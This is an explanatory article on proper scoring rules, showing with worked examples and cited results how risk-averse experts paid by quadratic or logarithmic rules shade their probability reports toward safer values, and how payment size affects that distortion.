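# Expected score and expected utility: how experts paid by scoring rules decide what to report

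## Scores, payments and what the expert maximises

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast based on what later happened. Statisticians and meteorologists use scoring rules to grade forecasts. Someone who buys forecasts can also use one to set the forecaster's pay. This is attractive because, under a suitable rule, a forecaster who wants the highest average payment does best to state the probability they really hold. But many people would accept a lower average payment to avoid a bad result, and under the same rule they may prefer to state a probability they do not hold.

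*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses the example of an investor who wants to know whether a project will succeed before she puts money into it, and an analyst who can do the research. The investor is the principal, who asks for the forecast and sets the payment rule. The analyst is the expert. After the research, the expert holds a belief p, the probability they assign to success, and reports a probability q to the investor. The report is truthful when q = p. The investor never sees p, so she cannot pay for truthfulness directly. But she eventually sees whether the project succeeds, so she can announce in advance a payment that depends on the report and the outcome.

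### Proper scoring rules

Write S1(q) for what the expert receives after reporting q if the project succeeds, and S0(q) for what they receive if it fails. The quadratic rule deducts the squared distance between report and outcome:

S(q, x) = 100[1 - (q - x)²], with x = 1 for success and x = 0 for failure.

An expert who reports probability q scores S1(q) = 100[1 - (1 - q)²] if the event happens and S0(q) = 100[1 - q²] if it doesn't. If the expert believes the event has probability p, their expected score is p·S1(q) + (1 - p)·S0(q).

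A scoring rule is proper if the truthful report gives the highest average score, whatever the expert's belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other report does as well. Truthful reporting has to score best for every belief because the investor must fix the rule without knowing p.

The proof for the quadratic rule takes one derivative, as Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on eliciting beliefs in experiments, shows. The average score is

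100[1 - p(1 - q)² - (1 - p)q²],

and its derivative with respect to q is 200[p(1 - q) - (1 - p)q], which simplifies to 200(p - q). The derivative is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the average peaks at q = p and nowhere else. The quadratic rule is strictly proper. The same algebra gives the cost of any other report: a report q loses exactly 100(p - q)² on average. Being 0.05 away from the belief therefore costs a quarter of a unit out of a possible 100, which is very little.

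The logarithmic rule pays a + b log q after a success and a + b log(1 - q) after a failure, with b positive, so the payment depends on the probability the expert gave to what happened. The derivative of the average score is b(p - q)/[q(1 - q)], which again changes sign only at q = p, so this rule is also strictly proper. Unlike the quadratic rule, it puts no limit on what the expert could owe as the report approaches certainty. With a = 100, b = 50 and natural logarithms, a report of 0.75 pays about 85.6 after a success and 30.7 after a failure. A report of 0.99 pays about 99.5 after a success, but after a failure the expert owes about 130.

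Some sensible-looking formulas are not proper. Suppose the investor paid 100q after a success and 100(1 - q) after a failure. An expert with belief 0.75 would average 62.5 by reporting truthfully and 75 by reporting that success is certain. Healy points out that under this linear rule, anyone who thinks success more likely than failure should report 1, and anyone who thinks it less likely should report 0. A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. Liu and Saona describe a rule that pays a fixed prize when the expert's report falls on the correct side of one half. An expert with belief 0.75 maximises their expected payment by reporting 0.75, but also by reporting 0.6 or 0.9.

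There is a general recipe behind the rules that work. Let G(p) be the average score of a truthful expert with belief p. Gneiting and Raftery, making rigorous a result of the statistician Leonard Savage from 1971, show that every proper rule for a yes-or-no event (leaving aside some technical cases at 0 and 1) has the form

S1(q) = G(q) + (1 - q)G′(q) and S0(q) = G(q) - qG′(q),

where G is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, and G′ is its slope. Strict properness requires strict convexity. For the quadratic rule G(p) is 100[1 - p(1 - p)]. A principal thus has infinitely many proper rules to choose from, one for each convex curve.

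Gneiting and Raftery credit the quadratic score to Brier in 1950 and trace the logarithmic score and the general notion of properness back at least to Good in 1952. They think Winkler and Murphy coined the term "proper" in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), these ideas developed in the 1970s into a principled method for judging forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and Savage used them as a foundation for subjective probability.

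### What a payment is worth

Suppose an analyst paid under the investor's quadratic rule believes the project will succeed with probability 0.75. If the analyst reports 0.75, the investor pays 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, an average of 81.25. If the analyst reports 0.5, the investor pays 75 either way. The truthful report pays 6.25 more on average, but it also carries a one in four chance of paying only 43.75, so an analyst who needs the money for rent might reasonably prefer the certain 75.

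Describing that preference requires distinguishing an amount of money from what it is worth to its owner. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made this distinction in a Latin paper of 1738, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He imagines a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats, an average of 10,000. Bernoulli thinks the man could reasonably sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. If he is right about both, the ticket's value cannot be calculated from its prizes and probabilities alone. Bernoulli proposes averaging the utility of the possible gains, meaning what each is worth to the person who would receive it, instead of the gains themselves.

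Bernoulli then proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. This formula supports the conclusions of the lottery story. A man whose whole wealth is 100 ducats should value the ticket at about 1,320 ducats, so he should gladly sell it for 9,000. A man with 100,000 should be glad to buy it at that price. Bernoulli's own example is a fair bet in which two players, each with 100 ducats, stake 50 each on an even chance. Each player will end up with either 50 or 150 ducats. Under the formula, that prospect is worth the same as a certain square root of 50 × 150, or a little under 87 ducats. Each player therefore loses the equivalent of more than 13 ducats by entering the bet, even though it is fair.

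Bernoulli proposed that people should average utilities. Two centuries later, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed why someone with orderly preferences must behave as though they average utilities. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles with known chances and ranks them without going in circles. Suppose also that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking, and that no outcome is so good or bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Then every outcome can be given a number u so that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its average u is higher. The person doesn't need to calculate anything. Pawitan and Lee (2021) write in *On rereading Savage* that such a person acts "as if he is maximizing a utility function". The numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem doesn't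 determine whether a second thousand is worth as much as the first, and it takes the chances as given. In 1954 Savage extended the argument to cases like the analyst's, where nobody supplies the chances and the probabilities are the person's own.

The shape of u is what separates the people in Bernoulli's story. A person is risk neutral if u is a rising straight line in money, u(z) = α + βz with β > 0, and risk averse if each further unit adds less utility than the last, so that u″(z) < 0. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure payment the person values as much as the gamble. For the investor's rule it is the amount CE that solves

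u(CE) = p·u(S1(q)) + (1 - p)·u(S0(q)).

A risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent is the average payment. A risk-averse person's is lower whenever the two payments differ.

Two families of utility functions do most of the work in this literature. Under constant absolute risk aversion,

u(z) = -e^(-θz), with -u″(z)/u′(z) = θ > 0,

adding the same sum to every outcome never changes which gamble the person prefers. The certainty equivalent of a random payment Z has the closed form -(1/θ) log E[e^(-θZ)], where E denotes the average. Liu and Saona note that θ depends on the unit of money: a person with θ = 0.01 per dollar has θ = 1 per hundred dollars, with no change in their preferences. Under constant relative risk aversion,

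u(w) = w^(1-γ)/(1 - γ), or log w when γ = 1, with -w·u″(w)/u′(w) = γ > 0,

where w is total wealth including the payment. Here multiplying every possible level of wealth by the same factor leaves preferences alone, and γ is a pure number. Bernoulli's logarithm is the case γ = 1. In the exponential family the expert's other money is irrelevant to the report. In the power family it matters a good deal.

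### The two objectives

The proof that the quadratic rule is proper concerns an expert who chooses q to maximise

p·S1(q) + (1 - p)·S0(q).

An expert who maximises expected utility chooses q to maximise

p·u(S1(q)) + (1 - p)·u(S0(q)).

If u is the straight line α + βz, the second expression equals α plus β times the first. Since β is positive, the two rank all reports identically, and every proper rule keeps its guarantee. (Bernoulli had already noticed that a straight-line utility gives back the ordinary rule of averages.)

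If u is curved, the expert in effect faces a different scoring rule, with scores u(S1(q)) and u(S0(q)). This new rule need not be proper even if the original was. Liu and Saona state that, for exponential utility, a rule is proper for the risk-averse agent if and only if the utility-transformed payments form a proper rule for a risk-neutral one. Properness therefore depends on both the rule and the expert's preferences, although people usually speak of it as a property of the rule alone.

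The table shows this for an expert with belief 0.75 under the quadratic rule. The last column gives the certainty equivalent of each report for exponential utility with θ = 0.03.

| Report q | Paid on success | Paid on failure | Average payment | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| 0.60 | 84.00 | 64.00 | 79.00 | 77.77 |
| 0.70 | 91.00 | 51.00 | 81.00 | 75.75 |
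| 0.75 | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 | 72.88 |
| 0.80 | 96.00 | 36.00 | 81.00 | 68.79 |
| 0.90 | 99.00 | 19.00 | 79.00 | 57.19 |
| 1.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 75.00 | 41.57 |

The average payment is highest at the truthful report, but among the reports listed, the certainty equivalent is highest at 0.60. This expert would even prefer the flat payment of 75 to the truthful report.

Even a mildly risk-averse expert may prefer to misreport. An expert with exponential utility prefers the sure 75 to the truthful report of 0.75 only if θ exceeds about 0.023. An expert with θ = 0.01 values the truthful report at 78.72, but values a report of 0.70 at 79.40. Reporting 0.70 instead of 0.75 lowers the average payment by a quarter of a unit and narrows the gap between the two possible payments from 50 to 40.

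Under a scoring rule, a report both states a probability and picks one pair of payments from the menu the investor has written. The analyst who reports 0.60 may have researched carefully and have no wish to mislead the investor. They have picked the pair of payments they like best, and the rule assigns 0.60 to that pair.

Bernoulli's merchant does much the same when he insures a cargo. His goods, worth 10,000 rubles, are on their way from Amsterdam to Petersburg, and five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, 300 more than the average loss of 500. On Bernoulli's logarithmic formula, the merchant should insure if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles. Paying the extra 300 rubles doesn't mean he is lying about the odds of shipwreck. The analyst insures by reporting a probability, so the insurance looks like a false opinion. Any remedy would have to change the terms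 of the payment or how the investor reads the report, because appealing to the analyst's honesty doesn't change the available payoffs.

### Grading forecasts and paying for them

Much of the confusion about scoring rules arises because people use the same formulas for two jobs. In elicitation, a score is meant to make the expert assess carefully and report honestly, while in evaluation it measures how good the stated probabilities turned out to be. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for obtaining probability judgements from experts, takes this distinction from Matheson and Winkler (1976).

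The expert's utility doesn't matter when scores are used for evaluation. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) uses scores to compare the predictions of fitted statistical models. A regression model isn't paid and doesn't shift its output towards one half to reduce the risk of a low payment, so only the average score matters. Properness is still important because an improper score can rank a worse forecast above a better one, regardless of anyone's attitude to money.

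The distinction between scores and payments is harder to maintain in an organisation than in theory. Gneiting and Raftery list rewarding people in forecasting jobs among the purposes of evaluation. Once a forecaster's bonus depends on the average score, the score is a payment, whatever the organisation calls it, and the forecaster's utility matters again. Terminology can also obscure the distinction, since Gneiting and Raftery mention that Bayesian statisticians often call the score itself a "utility". This usage is harmless for grading a model, but for a paid expert it assumes that utility is linear in the score, which is the point in question.

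A principal who pays a quadratic score in cash and reads q as the expert's belief is implicitly assuming that the expert is risk neutral and that money is worth the same to them whether or not the event occurs. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) sets out both assumptions and describes this reliance on assumptions about utility as perhaps the biggest recognised pitfall of paying people to state their beliefs. Mikkola and colleagues conclude that a principal who wants the expert's probability should, in principle, also find out the expert's attitude to risk.

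## How a curved utility moves the report away from the belief

Of the reports compared earlier, the analyst with belief 0.75 and θ = 0.03 preferred 0.60, but their best possible report is about 0.609. This figure comes from an equation that works for any smooth, risk-averse utility and any smooth proper rule for a yes-or-no event.

### The condition for the best report

The expert chooses q to maximise p·u(S1(q)) + (1 - p)·u(S0(q)). Changing the report changes both payments, and the general form of a proper rule determines by how much. Differentiating the general formulas for S1 and S0, in which G is a truthful expert's average score, gives

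S1′(q) = (1 - q)G″(q) and S0′(q) = -qG″(q).

Raising the report increases the expert's payment after a success and reduces it after a failure. For the quadratic rule, G″ is 200, so raising the report from 0.75 to 0.76 adds about 0.5 to the success payment and subtracts about 1.5 from the failure payment.

At the best report, a small change in either direction brings no gain in expected utility, so the derivative is zero. The positive factor G″(q) multiplies both terms and cancels, which leaves

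p(1 - q)u′(S1(q)) = (1 - p)q·u′(S0(q)).

Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of money to someone who already has that payment. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive this condition for every differentiable proper rule for a yes-or-no event. If the expert is risk averse, the left side falls to zero as q rises from 0 to 1, while the right side starts at zero and climbs. The two sides cross exactly once, so there is one best report. It rises with the expert's belief, and an expert who is certain reports 0 or 1. (The derivation needs a smooth utility function, so it fails at a kink like the one that loss aversion puts at zero.)

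The condition is easier to read in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a belief of 0.75 means odds of 3. Rearranging gives

q/(1 - q) = [p/(1 - p)] × [u′(S1(q))/u′(S0(q))].

The reported odds of success are the believed odds multiplied by the ratio of the expert's marginal utility after a success to that after a failure. A risk-neutral expert's marginal utility is constant, so the ratio is 1 and the report is truthful. If a risk-averse expert receives more after a success than after a failure, an extra unit of payment is worth less to them after a success, so the ratio is below 1 and they understate the odds.

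Suppose a risk-averse analyst with belief 0.75 considers reporting 0.74 instead. They would lose about 0.5 in the outcome they think has probability 0.75 and gain about 1.5 in the outcome they think has probability 0.25, so their average payment would barely change. But they value extra money more in the second outcome, where the truthful report pays 43.75, than in the first, where it pays 93.75. The first small step away from the truth is therefore like insurance that costs almost nothing, and a risk-averse expert always takes it. Each further step reduces the average payment by more and adds less benefit from evening out the payments, until these two effects balance at the best report.

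### Two worked examples

Let utility be the square root of money, u(z) = √z. Marginal utility is then 1/(2√z), and the ratio in the odds formula is √(S0/S1). At the truthful report of 0.75 this ratio is √(43.75/93.75), or about 0.68, so an extra unit after a failure is worth nearly half as much again as an extra unit after a success. The best report solves

q/(1 - q) = 3√(S0(q)/S1(q)).

A numerical search gives q ≈ 0.694. At that report, the investor pays about 90.6 after a success and 51.8 after a failure, so the marginal utility ratio is about 0.756. Multiplying this ratio by 3 gives odds of 2.27, or a probability of 0.694, which matches the search result.

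The expert's average payment falls by 100(0.75 - 0.694)², or about 0.31 out of 81.25. They give up less than half of one per cent of their average pay to cut the gap between the two payments from 50 to under 39. The investor receives a probability almost six percentage points too low.

The logarithmic rule with constant absolute risk aversion is a rare case with an exact formula. The payments a + b log q and a + b log(1 - q) differ by b log[q/(1 - q)], and marginal utility is proportional to e^(-θz), so the ratio of marginal utilities is [q/(1 - q)]^(-θb). Substituting this into the odds condition and collecting the terms in q gives

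q/(1 - q) = [p/(1 - p)]^(1/(1 + θb)),

or, as a probability,

q = 1/(1 + ((1 - p)/p)^(1/(1 + θb))).

With θb = 1, the expert reports the square root of the odds they believe. A belief of 0.9 means odds of 9, so they report odds of 3, which is a probability of 0.75. If a = 100 and b = 50, the truthful report would pay 94.7 after a success but leave the expert owing 15.1 after a failure. A report of 0.75 pays 85.6 after a success and 30.7 after a failure. The expert gives up about 3.6 in average payment to avoid the risk of owing money. In this example, a smaller b would bring the report closer to the belief, but smaller payments don't have that effect for every utility function.

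For an expert who is only slightly risk averse, the odds condition also yields an approximation. Write A for absolute risk aversion, -u″/u′, and treat it as constant over the range of payments. The report then falls short of the belief by roughly

A·p(1 - p)·[S1(p) - S0(p)].

With the quadratic rule, A = 0.001 and a belief of 0.75, the formula gives a shift of 0.0094, while the exact shift is 0.0091. The shift is proportional to the expert's risk aversion, A, and the resulting loss in average payment is proportional to A², so halving A halves the shift and quarters the loss. According to the formula, the shift is largest for beliefs near 0.21 and 0.79 under the quadratic rule, and near 0.18 and 0.82 under the logarithmic rule.

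Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, compares how far experts with exponential utility shift their reports from their beliefs under three proper rules. The spherical rule's score is the probability reported for the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. To put the rules on a common scale, Bickel makes them all pay one amount for complete confidence in the right answer and another for a report that treats all outcomes as equally likely. If those amounts are 1 and 0, an expert with θ = 1 and a belief of 0.85 reports about 0.67 under the logarithmic rule, 0.64 under the quadratic rule and 0.63 under the spherical rule.

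Bickel finds that the logarithmic rule usually moves reports least, which is surprising because it is the only one of the three rules with no limit on losses. It does so because, for reports between 0.5 and about 0.88, it leaves the smallest gap between the two payments, and that gap is what matters to an expert with exponential utility. The advantage depends on how the rules are scaled, as Bickel acknowledges, and it doesn't hold under every alternative scaling. When payments are small compared with the expert's tolerance for risk, all three rules produce small shifts.

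Bickel also doubts that people could reliably solve the condition without a computer. An expert with a printed table of payments wouldn't need to solve it, because they could pick the pair they liked best. An expert who sees only the formula may miss the best report by more than that report differs from their belief.

### The direction of the shift

Winkler and Murphy studied the problem in *Nonlinear Utility and the Probability Score* (1970), which Chambers, Healy and Lambert describe in *Dual Scoring* as probably the first result of this kind. According to Carvalho's *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (2015), they showed for specific utility functions that, under the quadratic rule, risk-averse experts report nearly even probabilities while risk-seeking experts report very sharp ones. Bickel cites their 1971 calculation, in which an expert with a quadratic utility function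 and a belief of 0.9 lowers the report by 0.2593, to about 0.64.

A risk-seeking expert gains more utility from each further unit of money than from the last. Suppose their utility is the square of money, and the investor uses the quadratic rule. For belief p and report q, the derivative of expected utility then has the sign of 3p - 1 - q, so the best report is 3p - 1, cut off at 0 and 1. An expert with belief 0.6 reports 0.8, and anyone whose belief exceeds two thirds reports that success is certain. Armantier and Treich note that under the usual rules, any risk seeker's best report is more extreme than their belief, provided the report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the belief is not exactly one half.

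Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove the corresponding result for risk-averse experts without choosing a particular utility function. If the expert's belief is between one half and 1, the report is strictly between one half and the belief. If the belief is below one half, the report is strictly between the belief and one half, and if it is exactly one half, the report is truthful. The proof assumes that the expert maximises expected utility, that the score is the only money at stake, and that utility is strictly increasing, twice differentiable and strictly concave. The scoring rule must be strictly proper and smooth, and its payments must have an upper limit. It must also treat the two outcomes alike, so that relabelling success as failure only swaps the payments. There is a further technical condition on reports near 0 and 1.

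If a rule treats the outcomes alike, the odds condition implies that a risk-averse expert whose belief is above one half will report a number between one half and that belief. Suppose the expert reported one half or less. The rule would then pay at least as much after a failure as after a success, so the ratio of marginal utility after a success to marginal utility after a failure would be at least 1. The reported odds would then be at least as high as the believed odds, which contradicts a report of one half or less. The report must therefore be above one half. The expert then receives more after a success, so the ratio is less than 1 and the report is below the belief.

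Greater risk aversion moves the report further from the belief. If one expert has higher absolute risk aversion than another at every level of money, the first expert's utility function is a concave transformation of the second's. The transformation multiplies the ratio of marginal utilities by another factor below 1, so two experts with the same belief can give quite different reports. Under the quadratic rule with exponential utility, an expert whose belief is 0.75 reports about 0.678 if θ = 0.01 and about 0.609 if θ = 0.03.

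By the same reasoning, a curved utility can make an expert report truthfully under an improper rule. A risk-neutral expert reports 0 or 1 under the linear rule, but Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller observe that an expert with logarithmic utility reports truthfully. The rule's payments are 100q and 100(1 - q), and their logarithms give the logarithmic scoring rule plus a constant, so this expert maximises the expected logarithmic score.

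### Rules that treat the outcomes differently

The pull towards one half comes from the fact that, under the usual rules, a report of one half pays the same whatever happens. Subtracting the general formula for S0 from the one for S1 gives

S1(q) - S0(q) = G′(q).

The two payments are equal where the curve G is flat, and a strictly convex curve can be flat only at its lowest point. For the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules, that point is one half. Armantier and Treich show that if the payments are equal at one half, risk-averse experts move their reports towards one half, even if the rule is not symmetric elsewhere.

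A scoring rule can put the safe report somewhere other than one half. Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) observes that the rules in the literature and in practice were always symmetric, meaning that a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected score was lowest at one half. It develops a family of asymmetric proper rules and applies one to a large set of precipitation forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster in a dry region is paid by a quadratic rule that adds 60 if it rains. The rule remains proper because the 60 doesn't depend on the report. The safe report is now 0.2, which pays 96 whether or not it rains. Suppose also that the forecaster has exponential utility with θ = 0.01 and believes the chance of rain is 0.4. Under the ordinary quadratic rule they would report about 0.433, which is closer to one half than their belief. Under the new rule they would report about 0.337, which is further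 from one half, because the safe report is below their belief. If they believed the chance of rain was 0.5, they would report about 0.40 under the new rule.

If the additional payment were 150, the forecaster would receive more when it rained whatever they reported, so no report would equalise the two payments. Every risk-averse forecaster who was uncertain would report a lower probability than they believed. An outside gain from the event has the same effect as a one-sided payment, so even a symmetric rule can stop moving reports towards one half.

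Chambers and colleagues give a formula that covers all these cases for exponential utility. The best report is the q that minimises

G(q) + (1/θ)·D(q, p),

where D is relative entropy, a measure of how far the report is from the belief that equals zero only when they coincide. The first term pulls the report towards the lowest point of G, and the second holds it near the belief. As θ falls towards zero the second term dominates, and the expert becomes truthful. Their main theorem is broader still. Under any continuous strictly proper rule there is exactly one best report for anyone whose preferences over payments are continuous and increasing and satisfy a convexity condition that covers risk aversion. This includes people whose choices don't reflect any single set of probabilities, for whom there is no belief to compare with the report.

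### Three or more outcomes

Suppose the project can end in full success, partial success or failure, and the analyst reports a probability for each. Write p1, p2 and p3 for the beliefs, q1, q2 and q3 for the reports, and Si for the payment if outcome i occurs. Bickel and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller both derive the condition

qi = pi·u′(Si)/[p1·u′(S1) + p2·u′(S2) + p3·u′(S3)].

To form the report, the expert multiplies each belief by the marginal utility of money in that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. As with two outcomes, this raises the reported probabilities of outcomes that pay little and lowers those of outcomes that pay well.

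It would be natural to expect every probability to move towards one third, but that is not what happens. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove a result about ratios instead. For rules that treat the outcomes alike and meet some mild technical conditions, if the expert thinks outcome i more likely than outcome j, then

pi/pj > qi/qj > 1.

The expert keeps the outcomes in the same order but reports smaller ratios between their probabilities. In one example, the beliefs are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65, and the expert has exponential utility with θb = 1 under the logarithmic rule. The best reports are then proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, which gives about 0.347, 0.142 and 0.511. The expert lowers the probability of the most likely outcome so much that both of the others rise, and the first goes from just below one third to just above it. The ratio between the most and least likely outcomes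 falls from 13 to about 3.6.

The expert's report therefore depends on which probabilities the investor requests. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller consider an expert who thinks three outcomes equally likely. If the investor requests all three probabilities, the expert reports one third for each. If she asks only about the first outcome, the expert moves the report towards one half. With the logarithmic rule and θb = 1, the report is about 0.414, so if three such experts each answered about a different outcome, their probabilities would add up to 1.24. Neither way of asking is always safer, because an expert with beliefs of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 reports truthfully when asked only about the first outcome but distorts the full list.

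### Taking reports at face value

An investor who treats reports as beliefs can make the wrong decision even when the distortion is modest. Suppose a project would earn her 30 if it succeeded and lose her 70 if it failed, so she breaks even at a probability of 0.70. The analyst with square-root utility believes the probability is 0.75, which makes the project worth 5 on average, but reports 0.694, so she turns it down. When the probability is low, the report is too high instead. An engineer with the same utility function who thinks a component has a 10 per cent chance of failing would report about 17 per cent, and the investor might pay for protection she doesn't need.

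Comparing reports from different experts is riskier. Suppose an investor uses the quadratic rule to pay two analysts with exponential utility. One has θ = 0.01, believes the first project has a 0.75 probability of success, and reports about 0.678. The other has θ = 0.03, believes the second project has a 0.80 probability of success, and reports about 0.637. If the projects are otherwise identical, the investor chooses the first because its reported probability is higher, even though the probability its analyst believes is lower.

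Researchers who use scoring rules to study beliefs face the same problem. In 2002 Nyarko and Schotter used the quadratic rule to elicit players' beliefs during repeated games, and found that these beliefs were extreme and volatile. In 2009 Palfrey and Wang paid new subjects to predict moves from those games under the quadratic, logarithmic and linear rules. Reports were most dispersed under the linear rule, and they argued that the two proper rules, the quadratic and logarithmic, seemed to produce forecasts closer to the actual frequencies. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest another reading, that people overreact badly to new information and risk aversion hides part of the overreaction by pulling their reports towards one half. They present this as a possibility that follows from the theory, and did not measure the subjects' risk aversion.

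Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that when there are at least three outcomes, an investor who takes a risk-averse expert's shaded reports at face value can rank a dominated option first. One option dominates another if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as high a chance of receiving that amount or more, and a strictly higher chance for some amount. Nobody who prefers more money to less would choose the dominated option, however cautious they were, so shaded reports can do worse than make the investor more cautious than she means to be.

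Their proof uses an investor who earns the same amount, say 100, from full or partial success and nothing from failure. For project A, the analyst thinks the three outcomes are equally likely, so the chance of earning 100 is two thirds. For project B, the analyst's beliefs are 0.69 for full success, 0.01 for partial success and 0.30 for failure, so the chance is 0.70 and B dominates A. Suppose the analyst has exponential utility with θb = 1 and is paid by the logarithmic rule. The analyst reports truthfully on A, because equal probabilities leave nothing to hedge, but reports about 0.562, 0.068 and 0.370 on B. The investor sees a failure probability of 0.37 for B and 0.33 for A, so she values B at 63 and A at 67, and funds A.

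With only two outcomes, this reversal can't happen if the beliefs come from the same expert under the same rule, because a higher belief always produces a higher report. With three, the analyst hedges on project B mostly by raising the reported probability of failure, because they consider the other badly paid outcome almost impossible.

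## Small payments, large payments and dangerous windfalls

The analyst shades the report to even out two payments, so the investor might hope to get a more honest report by making both payments smaller. Savage suggested this in 1971, in the paper that characterised proper scoring rules. Sono (2006) quotes Savage's reasoning in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on that paper's closing section. Savage thought a questioner would want the expert's pay to vary widely with the outcome, because that gives the expert a reason to think hard and needn't raise the average fee. But the wider the variation, the more the expert's numbers reflect the curvature of their utility function instead of their beliefs. He hoped that "small, or even purely symbolic" payments, added to the expert's usual fee, would be enough.

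The advice relies on a smooth utility curve being almost straight over a short stretch. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti called the corresponding assumption about money the hypothesis of rigidity. Suppose an expert has $1,000 apart from the payment, and their utility is the logarithm of their total wealth. A quadratic rule with a top payment of $1 can change the value of their next dollar by at most 0.1%. If they believe the probability is 0.75, they report 0.7499. With a top payment of $1,000, the value of their next dollar can fall by half, and they report 0.703.

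### When smaller payments help

Smaller payments don't always bring the report closer to the belief. The analyst with square-root utility, who reports 0.694 for a belief of 0.75, would give the same report whether the top payment was a dollar or a million dollars. Multiplying every payment by the same number changes both marginal utilities by the same factor, so their ratio and the report stay the same.

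Armantier and Treich and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller both prove a general result. It depends on relative risk aversion,

R(z) = -z·u″(z)/u′(z),

where z is the payment alone and not the expert's total wealth. Suppose the investor multiplies every payment by b, and success pays more than failure. The odds condition contains the ratio u′(bS1)/u′(bS0). Differentiating the logarithm of this ratio with respect to log b gives

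R(bS0) - R(bS1).

If R rises with the payment, this is negative, so larger payments push the ratio further below 1 and increase the shading. If R falls with the payment, larger payments reduce the shading. If R is constant, as it is for the square root, the scale makes no difference. Armantier and Treich explain the result as a contest between two effects. Larger payments make the expert richer whatever they report, which tends to make them less cautious, but they also widen the gap between the two outcomes. (In their own experiment, higher pay enlarged the bias, which suggests that relative risk aversion was rising.)

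For the expert with $1,000 and logarithmic utility, R(z) is z/(1,000 + z), which rises from 0 towards 1 as z grows. Smaller payments therefore always help. Larger payments do limited damage, because the report settles near 0.658 once the payments are much larger than the expert's other money.

The case of falling relative risk aversion is less familiar. Armantier and Treich give the example u(z) = -exp(1/(w + z)), where w is the expert's other wealth. If w is $100 and money is measured in thousands of dollars, an expert with a belief of 0.75 reports about 0.612 when the top payment is $10,000. Cutting the top payment to $1,000 lowers the report to 0.594, and cutting it to $100 lowers it to 0.585. With still smaller payments the report moves back toward the belief, reaching 0.675 at $10 and 0.739 at $1. An investor who had tried only the first two cuts might wrongly conclude that Savage was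 mistaken.

The theorem is consistent with an older result that reports approach beliefs as payments shrink to zero. The older result assumes that the expert has other wealth and that an extra dollar on top of it has a finite value. A small enough payment then covers only a short, nearly straight stretch of the utility curve. The square-root analyst doesn't meet this condition, because their utility depends on the payment alone and their marginal utility grows without limit as the payment approaches zero. Even when the condition holds, the older result only describes the limit, so a particular pay cut can still move the report further from the expert's belief.

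The investor could also pay the expert a flat fee, regardless of the report or the outcome. A fee leaves the gap between the two payments unchanged, so its effect depends on absolute risk aversion. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that a higher fee reduces shading if absolute risk aversion falls as the expert gets richer, and increases shading if it rises. Under exponential utility, the fee has no effect. For the square-root analyst, adding a fee of 900 to a quadratic rule with a top payment of 100 moves the report from 0.694 to 0.745. This is a large improvement, but the fee is nine times the rule's top payment. The fee also works only if the analyst treats it and the score payment as one sum of money.

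### The cost of thinking

Savage was earlier less hopeful about small payments. In *Psychological Probabilities*, an outline for a conference talk, Savage (1949) accepts that small bets would make it easy to measure someone's probabilities, but considers them a poor experimental technique. He asks people which of two events they would rather have a gift depend on, and insists that the gift be "something worth thinking for". He expects larger gifts to make the answers less random.

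Under a quadratic rule with a top payment of b dollars, a report that misses the expert's belief by d lowers the expected payment by bd². With a top payment of $1, missing by 0.1 loses one cent on average. If working out a careful answer takes effort that the expert values at 50 cents, they have no financial reason to make that effort when it would only correct an error smaller than √(0.5/b). The table compares this threshold with how far the expert who has $1,000 and logarithmic utility shades their report.

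| Top payment | Best report for a belief of 0.75 | Error that costs 50 cents on average |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.7499 | 0.71 |
| $100 | 0.741 | 0.07 |
| $1,000 | 0.703 | 0.02 |
| $10,000 | 0.666 | 0.007 |
| $100,000 | 0.659 | 0.002 |

At $1, risk aversion is not a problem, but the expert could give almost any answer and lose less than 50 cents. At $1,000, the expert has more reason to be careful but deliberately understates the probability by almost five percentage points. This expert probably gives the most useful reports when the payment is between $100 and $1,000. A richer expert could take larger payments before the understatement became serious, and a harder question would raise the smallest useful payment.

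Changing the scoring rule can't do much about the weak incentive near the truth. Under any smooth proper rule, a small error d lowers the expert's average score by about ½G″(p)d², where p is the expert's belief and G(p) is the average score for reporting it truthfully. G′ is the difference between the payment if the event happens and the payment if it doesn't. If payments must stay between 0 and 100, G′ must lie between -100 and 100, so G″ can average at most 200 across all beliefs. The quadratic rule has G″ = 200 everywhere. Any other such rule must therefore give a weaker incentive than the quadratic at some belief, as Healy shows for scores between 0 and 1. An investor who wants stronger incentives for every belief has to widen the range of payments, which brings back the problem of risk aversion.

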